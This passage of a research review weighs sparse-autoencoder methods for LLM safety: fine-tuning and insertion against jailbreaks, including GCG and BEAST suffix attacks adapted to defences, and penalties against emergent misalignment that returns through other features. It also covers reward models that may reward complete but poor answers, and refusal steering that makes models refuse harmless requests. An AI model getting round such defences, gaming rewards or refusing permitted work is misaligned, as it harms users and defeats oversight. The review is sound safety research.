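2. For each successful jailbreak, calculate the loss ‖z − c‖², where z is its own features on the last token.
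3. Train LoRA additions to the attention parts of the layers before layer 19 to reduce this loss.

In effect, this makes a successful jailbreak look like a refused one by layer 19. The later layers don't change, and they usually produce a refusal.

The target is an average over the refused prompts, and no real prompt produces it. If a feature has strength 5 on a tenth of those prompts and 0 on the rest, its target is 0.5. This may not matter for jailbreaks, because the model should give much the same answer to all of them.

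On 1,988 prompts held out from training, the results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 46% | 7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3.5% | 3.0% |

Accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.09%. The harmless requests come from OR-Bench, a set of prompts that look harmful but aren't, so the model hadn't simply learned to refuse anything suspicious.

The fine-tuning may have made the model vulnerable to a few prompts it had previously refused. Suresh and colleagues report that 90.39% of the jailbreaks that worked on the original model failed after fine-tuning. Those that still worked make up about 4.4% of all the test prompts, but the overall success rate was 7%. If both figures describe the same test set, about 50 prompts that the original model had refused now succeeded (own arithmetic).

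### What the jailbreak result leaves open

The test prompts were drawn at random from the same collection as the training prompts, so they probably use the same kinds of trick. Suresh and colleagues call jailbreaks out-of-distribution because they are unusual for the original model, but they are familiar to the fine-tuned model, which was trained on about 8,000 similar prompts. Smith and colleagues used different jailbreaks for training and testing, which is a harder test. Nobody attacked the fine-tuned model directly either, for instance by searching for a string of tokens that would restore the old behaviour.

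OR-Bench also doesn't cover harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. In one published example, a user asks for a scene where a fictional pupil posts damaging rumours about a classmate. The original model wrote the scene and the fine-tuned model refused. People may disagree about whether it should have refused, but a writer could run into many refusals like this. Testing the fine-tuned model on harmless role-play requests would show how common they are.

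The most important gap is that neither the paper nor its appendix includes a LoRA run without an SAE target. Two such runs would be easy to set up with the same prompts. One would train the model to write refusals in the ordinary way. The other would apply the same loss to the raw activations, pulling those of each successful jailbreak towards the average for the refused ones. If either run reached 7% with as little loss in MMLU score, the SAE would have added nothing to the result.

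Ordinary LoRA may also do well. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) finds that LoRA safety training without an SAE can improve safety while preserving general performance. It attributes this to LoRA making changes nearly at right angles to the directions that the model's weights already use most. The similarity between the two was usually below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 when training changed all the weights. A small loss on MMLU therefore doesn't show that the SAE made the fine-tuning more precise.

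Suresh and colleagues compare their model with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that checks prompts before they reach a model, which flagged only 48.3% of the same jailbreaks. But Prompt Guard wasn't trained on these prompts, so the comparison favours the fine-tuned model. A dense probe trained on the same 8,000 prompts would be a fairer baseline.

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) selects safety-related SAE features, finds a small set of directions that summarises them, and starts LoRA training from those directions instead of the usual starting values. A matching control is simple, because the same training can start without the SAE directions.

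### Answering questions about badly transcribed text

Suresh and colleagues applied the same alignment method to ordinary noise. Spoken-SQuAD replaces the passages in SQuAD with speech-recognition transcripts, which contain misspelled, split and substituted words. The researchers used 5,000 pairs of passages to move the features of the transcripts towards the average features of the clean versions. They then counted how often the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer.

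| Model | Clean text | Transcripts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.97% | 49.45% | 10.52 points |
| Fine-tuned | 67.88% | 58.33% | 9.55 points |

Suresh and colleagues say that the method nearly closes the gap to clean text, because the fine-tuned model scores 58.33% on transcripts and the original model scores 59.97% on clean passages. But fine-tuning raised the score on clean passages by 7.91 points, almost as much as the 8.88 points gained on transcripts (own arithmetic). Most of the gain on transcripts is therefore a general improvement, and the gap between the two kinds of text shrank by only about one point. With 5,351 test questions, each of the four scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so even that narrowing may be due to chance.

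The general improvement may come from the form of the answers. Exact matching gives no credit for "it was in 1985" when the reference is "1985". All the clean passages share one target, so that target can't contain the answer to any particular question, but it might make the model more likely to give a short answer. That would raise the score on both kinds of text. Scoring the answers by their overlap with the reference would help test this, as would instructing the original model more clearly to answer briefly.

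The lack of a control matters here too. The obvious control would be to fine-tune the same LoRA layers to answer questions about the transcripts. Training on clean passages alone would show how much of the gain is related to noise.

### Holding back features during fine-tuning

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) included the control that the alignment study lacks. They tried to stop emergent misalignment, where the effects of narrow harmful training spread to unrelated conversations. They built on *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which showed that some of GPT-4o's persona features could produce or suppress the misbehaviour.

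Ustaomeroglu and Qu first let the problem happen. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, then looked for the features responsible in an SAE with about 131,000 features:

1. They took the 250 features that had increased most and the 250 that had decreased most, measured on 44 test prompts.
2. They steered the original model with each feature to see whether it caused misbehaviour, and steered the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether this repaired it.
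3. They tested the most promising features at several strengths, and kept the 20 that worked best without making more than 10% of the replies incoherent.

They then started again from the original model and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For a feature that had increased in the misaligned model, the penalty on each token is

ReLU(z_new − z_original)²

where z_original is the feature's strength in a frozen copy of the original model. If the feature rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25. If it falls to 0.6, there is no penalty. For features that had decreased, the signs are the other way round. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning removes a direction altogether, while this penalty leaves the feature available for its normal uses.

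The model was supposed to keep giving bad financial advice, as the training data taught, without misbehaving elsewhere. Two language models judged its replies to 29 other prompts about subjects such as deception, power and illegal acts. Ordinary fine-tuning led to misaligned replies 40% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. A moderate penalty lowered this to 21%. A very strong one lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of the replies were then incoherent. Freezing the layers above the SAE worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence.

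The 20 features found with financial advice also worked for other kinds of training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu used them to constrain training in six domains, including bad legal advice and insecure code, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models became about 4% less likely to give the bad advice they had trained on. Two other models, each with its own SAE and selected features, showed the same pattern.

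Penalising 20 random features had no effect. Penalising the 20 features that had changed most, without testing them by steering, helped only partly. Mixing up which features were penalised for rising and which for falling also weakened the effect. These controls show that the benefit depends on the choice of features, whereas the alignment study does not show this for its target.

The method also gave a better trade-off between safety and performance on the trained task than inoculation prompting, a penalty on any change in the model's predictions, steering during training, and steering after training. None of these alternatives applies the same one-sided penalty to directions found without an SAE, such as the average difference between the original and misaligned activations, so the advantage could come from the kind of penalty rather than the SAE.

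The test has only 29 prompts, so one prompt makes up 3.4% of it and the difference between 3% and zero is hardly meaningful. None of the prompts is about finance, so the test can't detect misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. Other researchers have found this kind of misbehaviour after inoculation prompting.

All the training domains in the transfer test also teach something harmful. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares several penalties of this kind and includes fine-tuning on harmless datasets to check whether a defence interferes with normal learning. A company would want that check before using such a penalty on every model it fine-tunes, since it wouldn't know beforehand which datasets cause emergent misalignment.

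### How the misalignment came back

Most of these results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty.

They considered three explanations. The SAE's features might have changed meaning as the model changed, but the SAE continued to reconstruct the activations well, which counts against this. The layers above the SAE might have learned to produce the behaviour on their own, but the behaviour also returned when those layers were frozen. The third explanation is that the model found other directions at layer 20 or earlier that had the same effect as the 20 blocked features.

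Two more experiments support this result. When the researchers replaced the layer-20 activations with the original model's while the retrained model wrote its replies, misalignment disappeared, so the cause was already present at that layer. Another search for harmful features at layer 20 found a new set, and penalising both sets together kept misalignment lower during long training.

Blocking a short list of features can therefore slow the learning of a behaviour without preventing it, because the model may learn the same behaviour through features that aren't on the list. This becomes more likely the longer the model is trained on data that reward the behaviour. A developer could repeat the search for features during training, but each new search would have to wait until some misbehaviour had appeared.

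*SAE-FD* (2026) and *From Weights to Features* (2026) also use SAE features, aiming to reduce forgetting, which happens when training on a new task makes a model worse at earlier ones. *SAE-FD* measures average accuracy across all tasks and how much performance on the earlier ones drops. Retaining earlier abilities is useful, but it concerns tasks the model has already trained on, so it isn't evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

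### Features in reward models

Developers often train a chatbot to give answers that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model relies on a misleading pattern, the chatbot may learn to exploit it. *SAFER* (2025) uses an SAE to find safety-related features in a reward model, and tests them by corrupting and cleaning the preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that reward models train on. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an SAE into the reward model.

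However, the features that separate good answers from bad ones may not represent quality. Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B's activations as the model processed reasoning that had earned high or low rewards. A selected group of the SAE's 16,384 features separated the two classes well, with a silhouette score of 0.79, compared with only 0.005 for all the features. The score is near 1 when classes form tight, separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap.

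Nagilla and colleagues then checked what the selected features had picked up. A simple classifier based on word counts could already distinguish high-reward from low-reward answers, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83. Three signs of a finished answer (its length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed final result) gave an AUROC of 0.70 without any model activations. The result was boxed in 99% of the high-reward answers and 69% of the low-reward ones. An SAE trained without the rewards didn't separate the two classes at all.

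The selected features therefore mostly indicate whether the model finished its answer. A reward model based on them could give high scores to complete but badly reasoned solutions, and would have little basis for ranking answers that are all complete. Comparing only finished answers would test whether any of the features track the quality of the reasoning.

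## Running a model through its sparse features: insertion and steering

An SAE can change a model's activations while it is answering, whereas fine-tuning changes its weights beforehand. Insertion replaces the whole activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and steering raises or lowers a single feature. Both have made jailbreaks less successful. But the main study of insertion didn't measure its effect on ordinary questions, and steering a refusal feature made a model much worse at answering them.

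### What each method does to the activation

Insertion discards the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. In Smith and colleagues' test, discarding it made probes worse at detecting unfamiliar harmful requests.

Steering usually keeps the error. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe, the researcher clamps one feature to a chosen strength α, decodes the result and adds e back. Everything except the clamped feature then cancels out, leaving

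x_new = x + (α − z) d

where x is the original activation, z is the feature's original strength and d is its direction. If the feature has a strength of 1 and we clamp it to 12, the next layer receives the original activation plus 11 times d.

The SAE therefore supplies only a direction and the size of the step. Simpler methods can also find a direction, such as subtracting the average activation on prompts the model answers from the average on prompts it refuses. SAE steering has to outperform the resulting steering vectors to justify using an SAE.

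### Jailbreaks against a model with an SAE inserted

Saiyed and colleagues inserted publicly available SAEs at one layer in each of six Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They used two white-box attacks, GCG and BEAST, which use access to the model's internals to optimise a suffix added to a harmful request. They optimised some suffixes against the ordinary model and others against the model with the SAE in place, to adapt them to the defence.

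The table shows how often GCG succeeded on about 218 harmful requests per model.

| Model | Ordinary model, no suffix | Ordinary model, own suffix | SAE model, no suffix | SAE model, ordinary model's suffix | SAE model, adapted suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 13.8% | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 29.6% | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 52.8% | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
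| LLaMA 8B | 18.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| LLaMA 70B | 21.6% | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

Saiyed and colleagues report that the median attack success rate fell from 55% to 19% when each suffix was optimised for the model it attacked. Adapting the attack made a big difference for some models, raising the success rate against the SAE model from 9.2% to 38.1% on Gemma 9B.

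On both LLaMA models, however, the adapted suffix worked less often than no suffix at all, which makes it a poor test of the defence. If the attacker chose the most successful of the three options for each SAE model, the average success rate would still be much lower than for the ordinary models, at 27% compared with 59% (own arithmetic).

The BEAST results are harder to interpret. The median fell from 19.4% to 9.7%, but on four of the six ordinary models, adding a BEAST suffix worked less often than making the harmful request alone.

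In the black-box tests, where the attacker can only send prompts, Saiyed and colleagues used 1,500 jailbreak prompts from three collections. The measured benefit depended on which classifier judged success. The average success rate was 23% without the SAE and 16% with it according to one classifier, and 45% and 41% according to another. The confidence intervals overlapped in both cases.

A third method, which counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, gave success rates of 96% without the SAE and 97% with it. So the SAE models apparently didn't refuse more often, although a list of phrases can miss refusals that use other words. If the SAE models gave fewer harmful replies, it may be because their replies became less competent.

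### The effect of layer and sparsity

Saiyed and colleagues also varied the number of active features, using SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 9B. These figures are for suffixes optimised against the ordinary model:

| Active features (L0) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

The attack success rate also depended on the SAE's layer. On Gemma 9B, the same kind of attack succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. On Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 32% at layer 3, zero at layer 7 and 60% at layer 23, which is no better than the 59% without an SAE. Saiyed and colleagues recommend middle layers as a compromise between blocking attacks and preserving normal behaviour.

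The choice of SAE can matter as much as the layer. At layer 19 of LLaMA 8B, the attack success rate was 0.5% with one public SAE and 22.5% with another. None of the layer and sparsity tests used adapted suffixes, so they measure how easily an SAE disrupts an existing attack, not how well it resists a new one.

It is also unclear how much insertion harms ordinary use, though Gao and colleagues' test on GPT-4 showed that it can. Saiyed and colleagues measure "clean" performance with harmful requests that have no suffix, so a model that produced only gibberish would look perfectly safe. They didn't test general knowledge, reasoning or everyday conversation.

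### Would any bottleneck do?

Saiyed and colleagues argue that the SAE protects the model by acting as a bottleneck, because forcing activations through a few features leaves an attacker with fewer useful directions to search. On LLaMA 8B, inserting the SAE raised the average cosine similarity between successive steps of the GCG search from 0.50 to 0.80. The search also ended with a 31% higher loss, meaning it finished further from its goal.

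They conclude that the defence doesn't work by hiding gradients, since gradients still flow through the SAE. But these gradients pass only through features that are already active, so the attacker gets no information from them about the thousands that are off. The search may have failed because it lacked this information, in which case a better search could succeed. The poor results of the adapted suffixes on LLaMA fit this explanation.

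Saiyed and colleagues increased the search from 500 to 1,500 steps on 50 prompts, but this longer attack doesn't settle the question. They report how suffixes transferred between the ordinary and SAE versions of each model, rather than how often the longer adapted attack succeeded against the SAE model itself, which is more important.

They also argue that attacks rely on a shared set of features, because the features activated by different attack suffixes overlapped by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.09 between attack suffixes and random text. But their appendix gives an overlap of 0.33 between different random texts, so attack suffixes are hardly more alike than random texts are. The low overlap between the two groups shows only that they are different kinds of text.

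The bottleneck explanation could hold even if the features had no meaning. The sparsity results don't show that meaning matters either. An SAE with fewer active features usually reconstructs the activation less accurately, so its extra protection could come from the larger reconstruction error.

Comparing the SAE with plain compression or noise would help separate these possibilities, but Saiyed and colleagues didn't do so. The closest match would be PCA with just enough directions to give the same squared error. Like the SAE, PCA always changes a given activation in the same way, while random noise forces an attacker to find a suffix that works on average. The comparison would need to adapt the attacks to each alternative.

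Noise is a serious alternative, because a defence can disrupt jailbreaks without a dictionary of features. Saiyed and colleagues cite a defence called Smoothed Embeddings, which adds noise to the model's input vectors and reduced GCG's success on another model, Vicuna, from 94% to 0%. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) assumes that successful jailbreaks are fragile and uses noise to make them fail so that they can be detected. It reports that this still works against adapted attacks. These studies used different models and attacks from the SAE study, so we can't rank the methods.

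### Raising a refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, refuse more harmful requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on layer 6 and recorded which features were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal.

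They then raised candidate features on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a safety benchmark. Feature 22373 increased refusals most consistently, so they clamped it to 10 or 12 in the main tests. For comparison, they gave the unsteered model a system prompt telling it to consider safety before answering.

| | No change | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
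| Successful multi-turn jailbreaks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy (school maths) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

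Steering with the feature at 10 made the model refuse 32 more of every 100 harmful Wild Guard prompts, but also 35 more of every 100 harmless ones. The feature seems to increase refusals in general, largely regardless of whether the request is harmful.

The loss of ability is more surprising. At 12, MMLU accuracy was not far above the 25% that guessing would give. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the low score came from wrong answers. The model chose option C much more often than the others on MMLU. Accuracy fell even in subjects such as maths, which have no obvious connection with safety.

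To check whether the safety feature itself caused the damage, they raised a feature for Western philosophy instead. This could harm benchmark scores even more than raising the safety feature, and in one reply the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from steering itself, at least with this SAE and at these strengths.

Steering had similar effects on Llama 3.1 8B. It raised refusals of harmful Wild Guard prompts from 60% to 80%, but also raised refusals of harmless ones from 3% to 12% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%. Suresh and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced jailbreaks on the same family of models with almost no loss of MMLU accuracy.

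The system prompt stopped more multi-turn jailbreaks than steering did at either strength, with almost no loss on the benchmarks. However, it was less effective on single Wild Guard prompts and caused more false refusals on XSTest.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is harmful. That would leave most ordinary questions unsteered. But the system would depend on the classifier to recognise unfamiliar attacks, and the developer could block prompts that the classifier confidently flags instead of steering the model.

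Choosing the right feature still matters. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a selected refusal feature gave the highest refusal rates on harmful prompts, while steering with a random feature almost eliminated refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Disturbing a model's activations can therefore make it less safe.

Steering for an unrelated purpose carries the same risk. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that ordinary steering vectors change how often jailbreaks succeed, and that the change depends on the vector's overlap with the model's refusal direction. Removing the overlapping part reduced this effect in Qwen models of several sizes. Steering with an SAE feature also adds a direction, so a developer could check that direction's overlap with the refusal direction before using the feature.

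### SAE features against simpler steering vectors

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on 500 concepts, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The aim was to make the model bring a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

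score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that gets 2, 1 and 2 points has an overall score of 1.5. An answer that gets 0 points on any of the three has an overall score of 0, so a model can't do well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
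| SAE feature | 0.165 |

The third method is the simple steering vector described earlier, calculated here from texts with and without the concept. It needs labelled examples, but a language model can write them cheaply. Using the same examples to choose the SAE feature didn't help (the score was 0.157). A feature that detects a concept well may still be bad at making the model produce it.

The SAE features may have done badly partly because their automatic descriptions were wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Their SAE features came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but still did worse than prompting.

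This comparison favours the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches that passed their filters, one of which selects features with a strong effect on the output. *AxBench* tested LoRA on a different set of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts than on the original ones, so their concepts may be easier. Testing LoRA and the simple steering vectors on the same concepts would show whether the SAE has an advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for deployed models.

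### Whether interpretable features steer better

An SAE might still be worth using if its most interpretable features were also the best for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, using 90 SAEs of five designs on three models. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with *AxBench*.

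Across the SAEs, the interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. This means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time (own arithmetic, ignoring ties).

Wang and colleagues suspected that features with little effect on the output were hiding a stronger relationship. They therefore selected features by how much raising them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token:

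ΔC = −log(p_after) + log(p_before)

If the top token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, ΔC is about −0.47. They looked for large changes in either direction and, for each SAE, kept the group of features that steered best. This selection roughly doubled the steering scores, but the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. The more interpretable SAE steered better in only about 54% of pairs.

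The correlation compares whole SAEs, not individual features, so a clearly described feature may still steer better than an obscure one in the same SAE. Some of the fall may be noise, because each steering score is now based on fewer features. But a good interpretability score is evidently not enough to choose an SAE for steering. Someone who wants to control refusals would do better to increase each candidate feature's activation and measure how the model responds to harmful and harmless prompts and how it scores on ordinary benchmarks.

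## How robust the features themselves are

Every use of SAE features so far depends on a feature being active when its concept appears, even in a new form. Interpretability scores are a poor measure of this, because people name a feature by looking at texts that activate it and never see the texts it misses. In public SAEs, common features respond to roughly nine in ten new texts that closely resemble their known examples. They are less reliable in larger dictionaries, and a second SAE trained on the same data may not contain them.

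### How often a feature misses its concept

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the chance that it activates on texts similar to those already known to activate it. They measure it in three steps:

1. Collect 15 short passages that activate the feature from 2 million tokens of ordinary text.
2. Show these passages to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and have it write ten new ones like them.
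3. Run the new passages through the original model and its SAE, and count how many activate the feature.

For a feature that responds to watermelons, the new passages might include a sorbet recipe and a watermelon-eating contest. If eight of the ten activate the feature, its sensitivity is 0.8. GPT-4.1-mini gets no description of the feature, so a bad description can't lower the score.

On Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million, so the larger dictionary roughly doubled the share of misses, from about 7% to 14%. The drop in sensitivity remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often each feature is active, and wider SAEs were less sensitive in all seven designs they tested. At a fixed dictionary size, SAEs with more active features were more sensitive.

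Some features with good interpretability scores still had poor sensitivity. In one of the million-feature SAEs, 1,347 of the features tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of these failed to activate on at least half of the new passages, including 23 that failed to activate on at least 80%.

GPT-4.1-mini might have written poor imitations. To check this, annotators rated 62 passages that had failed to activate clearly interpretable features. They also rated real examples and passages written for other features, without knowing which was which. They judged 79% of the failed passages to be indistinguishable from the feature's known examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. Some failures to activate may still be correct, since 15 examples might not show exactly where a narrow concept ends, and larger SAEs have more narrow features.

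The averages also leave out many features. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 examples in the 2 million tokens, and any that often stopped activating when they shortened the passages that activated it. This removed 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the million-feature ones. A feature for a rare kind of dangerous request would probably be removed.

More importantly for out-of-distribution use, the new passages are imitations of the old ones. Kantamneni and colleagues' living-room feature detected the English phrase almost perfectly, so it would probably score well on this test, but it did not activate on the French phrase. The test would measure robustness to unfamiliar text if the language model rewrote each passage in other languages and styles.

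### How a specific feature takes over from a general one

A feature sometimes fails to activate on an input it should detect because a more specific feature activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. For example, one SAE feature on Gemma 2 2B seems to detect words starting with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word is active.

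It happens because SAE training rewards using fewer features. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. An SAE can represent this activation in two ways:

| | Active features | Sum of strengths | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 | 0 |
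| Absorption | A combined feature at 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

The combined feature points halfway between the two directions. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty because it uses one feature instead of two. The SAE therefore has a lower loss if the general feature stays off whenever the word is "short".

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the SAE's version of the general feature switched off whenever the specific one was active.

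In Gemma, the "short" feature overlaps only slightly with a dense probe's "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the general "starts with S" feature does on other words, so it contributes about as much along that direction. Ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had little effect if the researchers first removed the feature's component along the probe's direction. The model still represented the fact that "short" starts with S, but the SAE had moved this information from the general feature to the "short" feature.

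Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. Their measure probably underestimates it, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and a single other feature clearly takes over.

### What absorption does to a sparse probe

Absorption can make a sparse probe fail when the mix of words changes. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of absorption from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature responded to female words and names, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature did not respond to "Lily", which had its own feature.

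Suppose someone trains a sparse probe to detect female characters, using stories in which hardly anyone is called Lily. The probe would select the general feature but not the Lily feature, which would hardly improve its accuracy on those stories. On new stories about Lily, it would miss the main character. A dense probe is trained directly on the model's activations, so it could still detect the female direction in the activation for "Lily".

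A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions could also find the general female direction, because the Lily feature's direction includes it and the decoder puts it back. Absorption therefore doesn't explain why Smith and colleagues' probes got worse at detecting unfamiliar harmful requests when they used reconstructions. It could explain part of the remaining gap between those probes and the sparse ones.

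Absorption might also contribute to the living-room failure, if the SAE has a separate feature for the French phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues wouldn't have found such a feature, because they used English text to select the eight features they examined. Searching the whole dictionary for features active on the French phrase would show whether it exists.

### Nested dictionaries as a remedy

Bussmann and colleagues' remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. In their largest version, the SAE has to reconstruct each activation five times, using its first 2,048 features, then its first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss adds up all five errors:

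loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the dictionary sizes m

In the example of "short", suppose the smallest dictionary contains "starts with S" but not the more specific feature. Its squared error is 1 if the general feature is active at strength 1, and 2 if that feature stays off. The general feature now has to cover "short" as well, even though a later feature describes the word more precisely.

This worked well on Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features instead of the exact number for each token. But the Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

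However, reducing absorption hasn't clearly made classifiers more robust. Newer SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, brought no significant improvement in Kantamneni and colleagues' probing comparison. Larger Matryoshka SAEs were also less sensitive in Tian and colleagues' test, so absorption can't be the only reason that features miss their concepts.

### Training on text with missing words

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, change the training text instead of the SAE. They replace a random 30% of the tokens with "...", run the language model on the altered text, and train the SAE on the model's activations. This is meant to break up combinations of words that often occur together, so that the SAE can't rely on them.

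They applied the method to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 features on two models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The table gives each score without masking, then with it. A higher absorption score means less absorption.

| Active features (L0) | Pythia, absorption score | Pythia, sparse probing | Gemma, absorption score | Gemma, sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 → 88.5 | 73.5 → 75.6 | 90.8 → 94.6 | 74.5 → 74.2 |
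| 40 | 91.6 → 93.5 | 75.1 → 77.1 | 97.4 → 98.8 | 73.3 → 77.3 |
| 80 | 94.7 → 96.4 | 78.7 → 77.7 | 99.0 → 97.3 | 74.7 → 74.2 |
| 160 | 97.4 → 98.0 | 79.6 → 79.6 | 99.2 → 99.0 | 75.7 → 75.4 |

Masking reduced absorption at every setting on Pythia, but only at the two lowest values of L0 on Gemma. Probing on Gemma improved by four points at one setting and got slightly worse at the other three, so Narayanaswamy and colleagues overstate the results when they call the improvement in probing consistent. Their largest gain, nearly 12 points on Pythia, was in spurious correlation removal. In 2026, Chanin advised researchers to stop using that test.

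They also ran the eight covariate-shift tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' study, using SAEs with an L0 of 20. Masking raised the average AUROC of the sparse probes by 1.48 points on Pythia and 2.4 points on Gemma. Dense probes trained on the models' activations still did better on both.

Even these gains are uncertain. With 300 test examples per dataset, chance can move an average over eight datasets by nearly one point (own arithmetic), and retraining the SAE would add more variation. An L0 of 20 is also the setting where masking reduced absorption most. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE with an L0 of 114 for these tasks, and masking might not help an SAE like that.

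The explanation for the gains is doubtful too. Replacing whole words can't separate "short" from "starts with S", because the two always occur in the same word. Masking may help simply because it exposes the SAE to a wider range of activations. Training another SAE on more varied text, without masking, would test this.

### A different seed gives different features

If SAEs find the concepts that the model really uses, the random seed that sets their initial weights shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner.

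Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features, and two with about 131,000 each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. Someone who wanted a classifier for legal citations might find a suitable feature in one SAE and nothing similar in the other.

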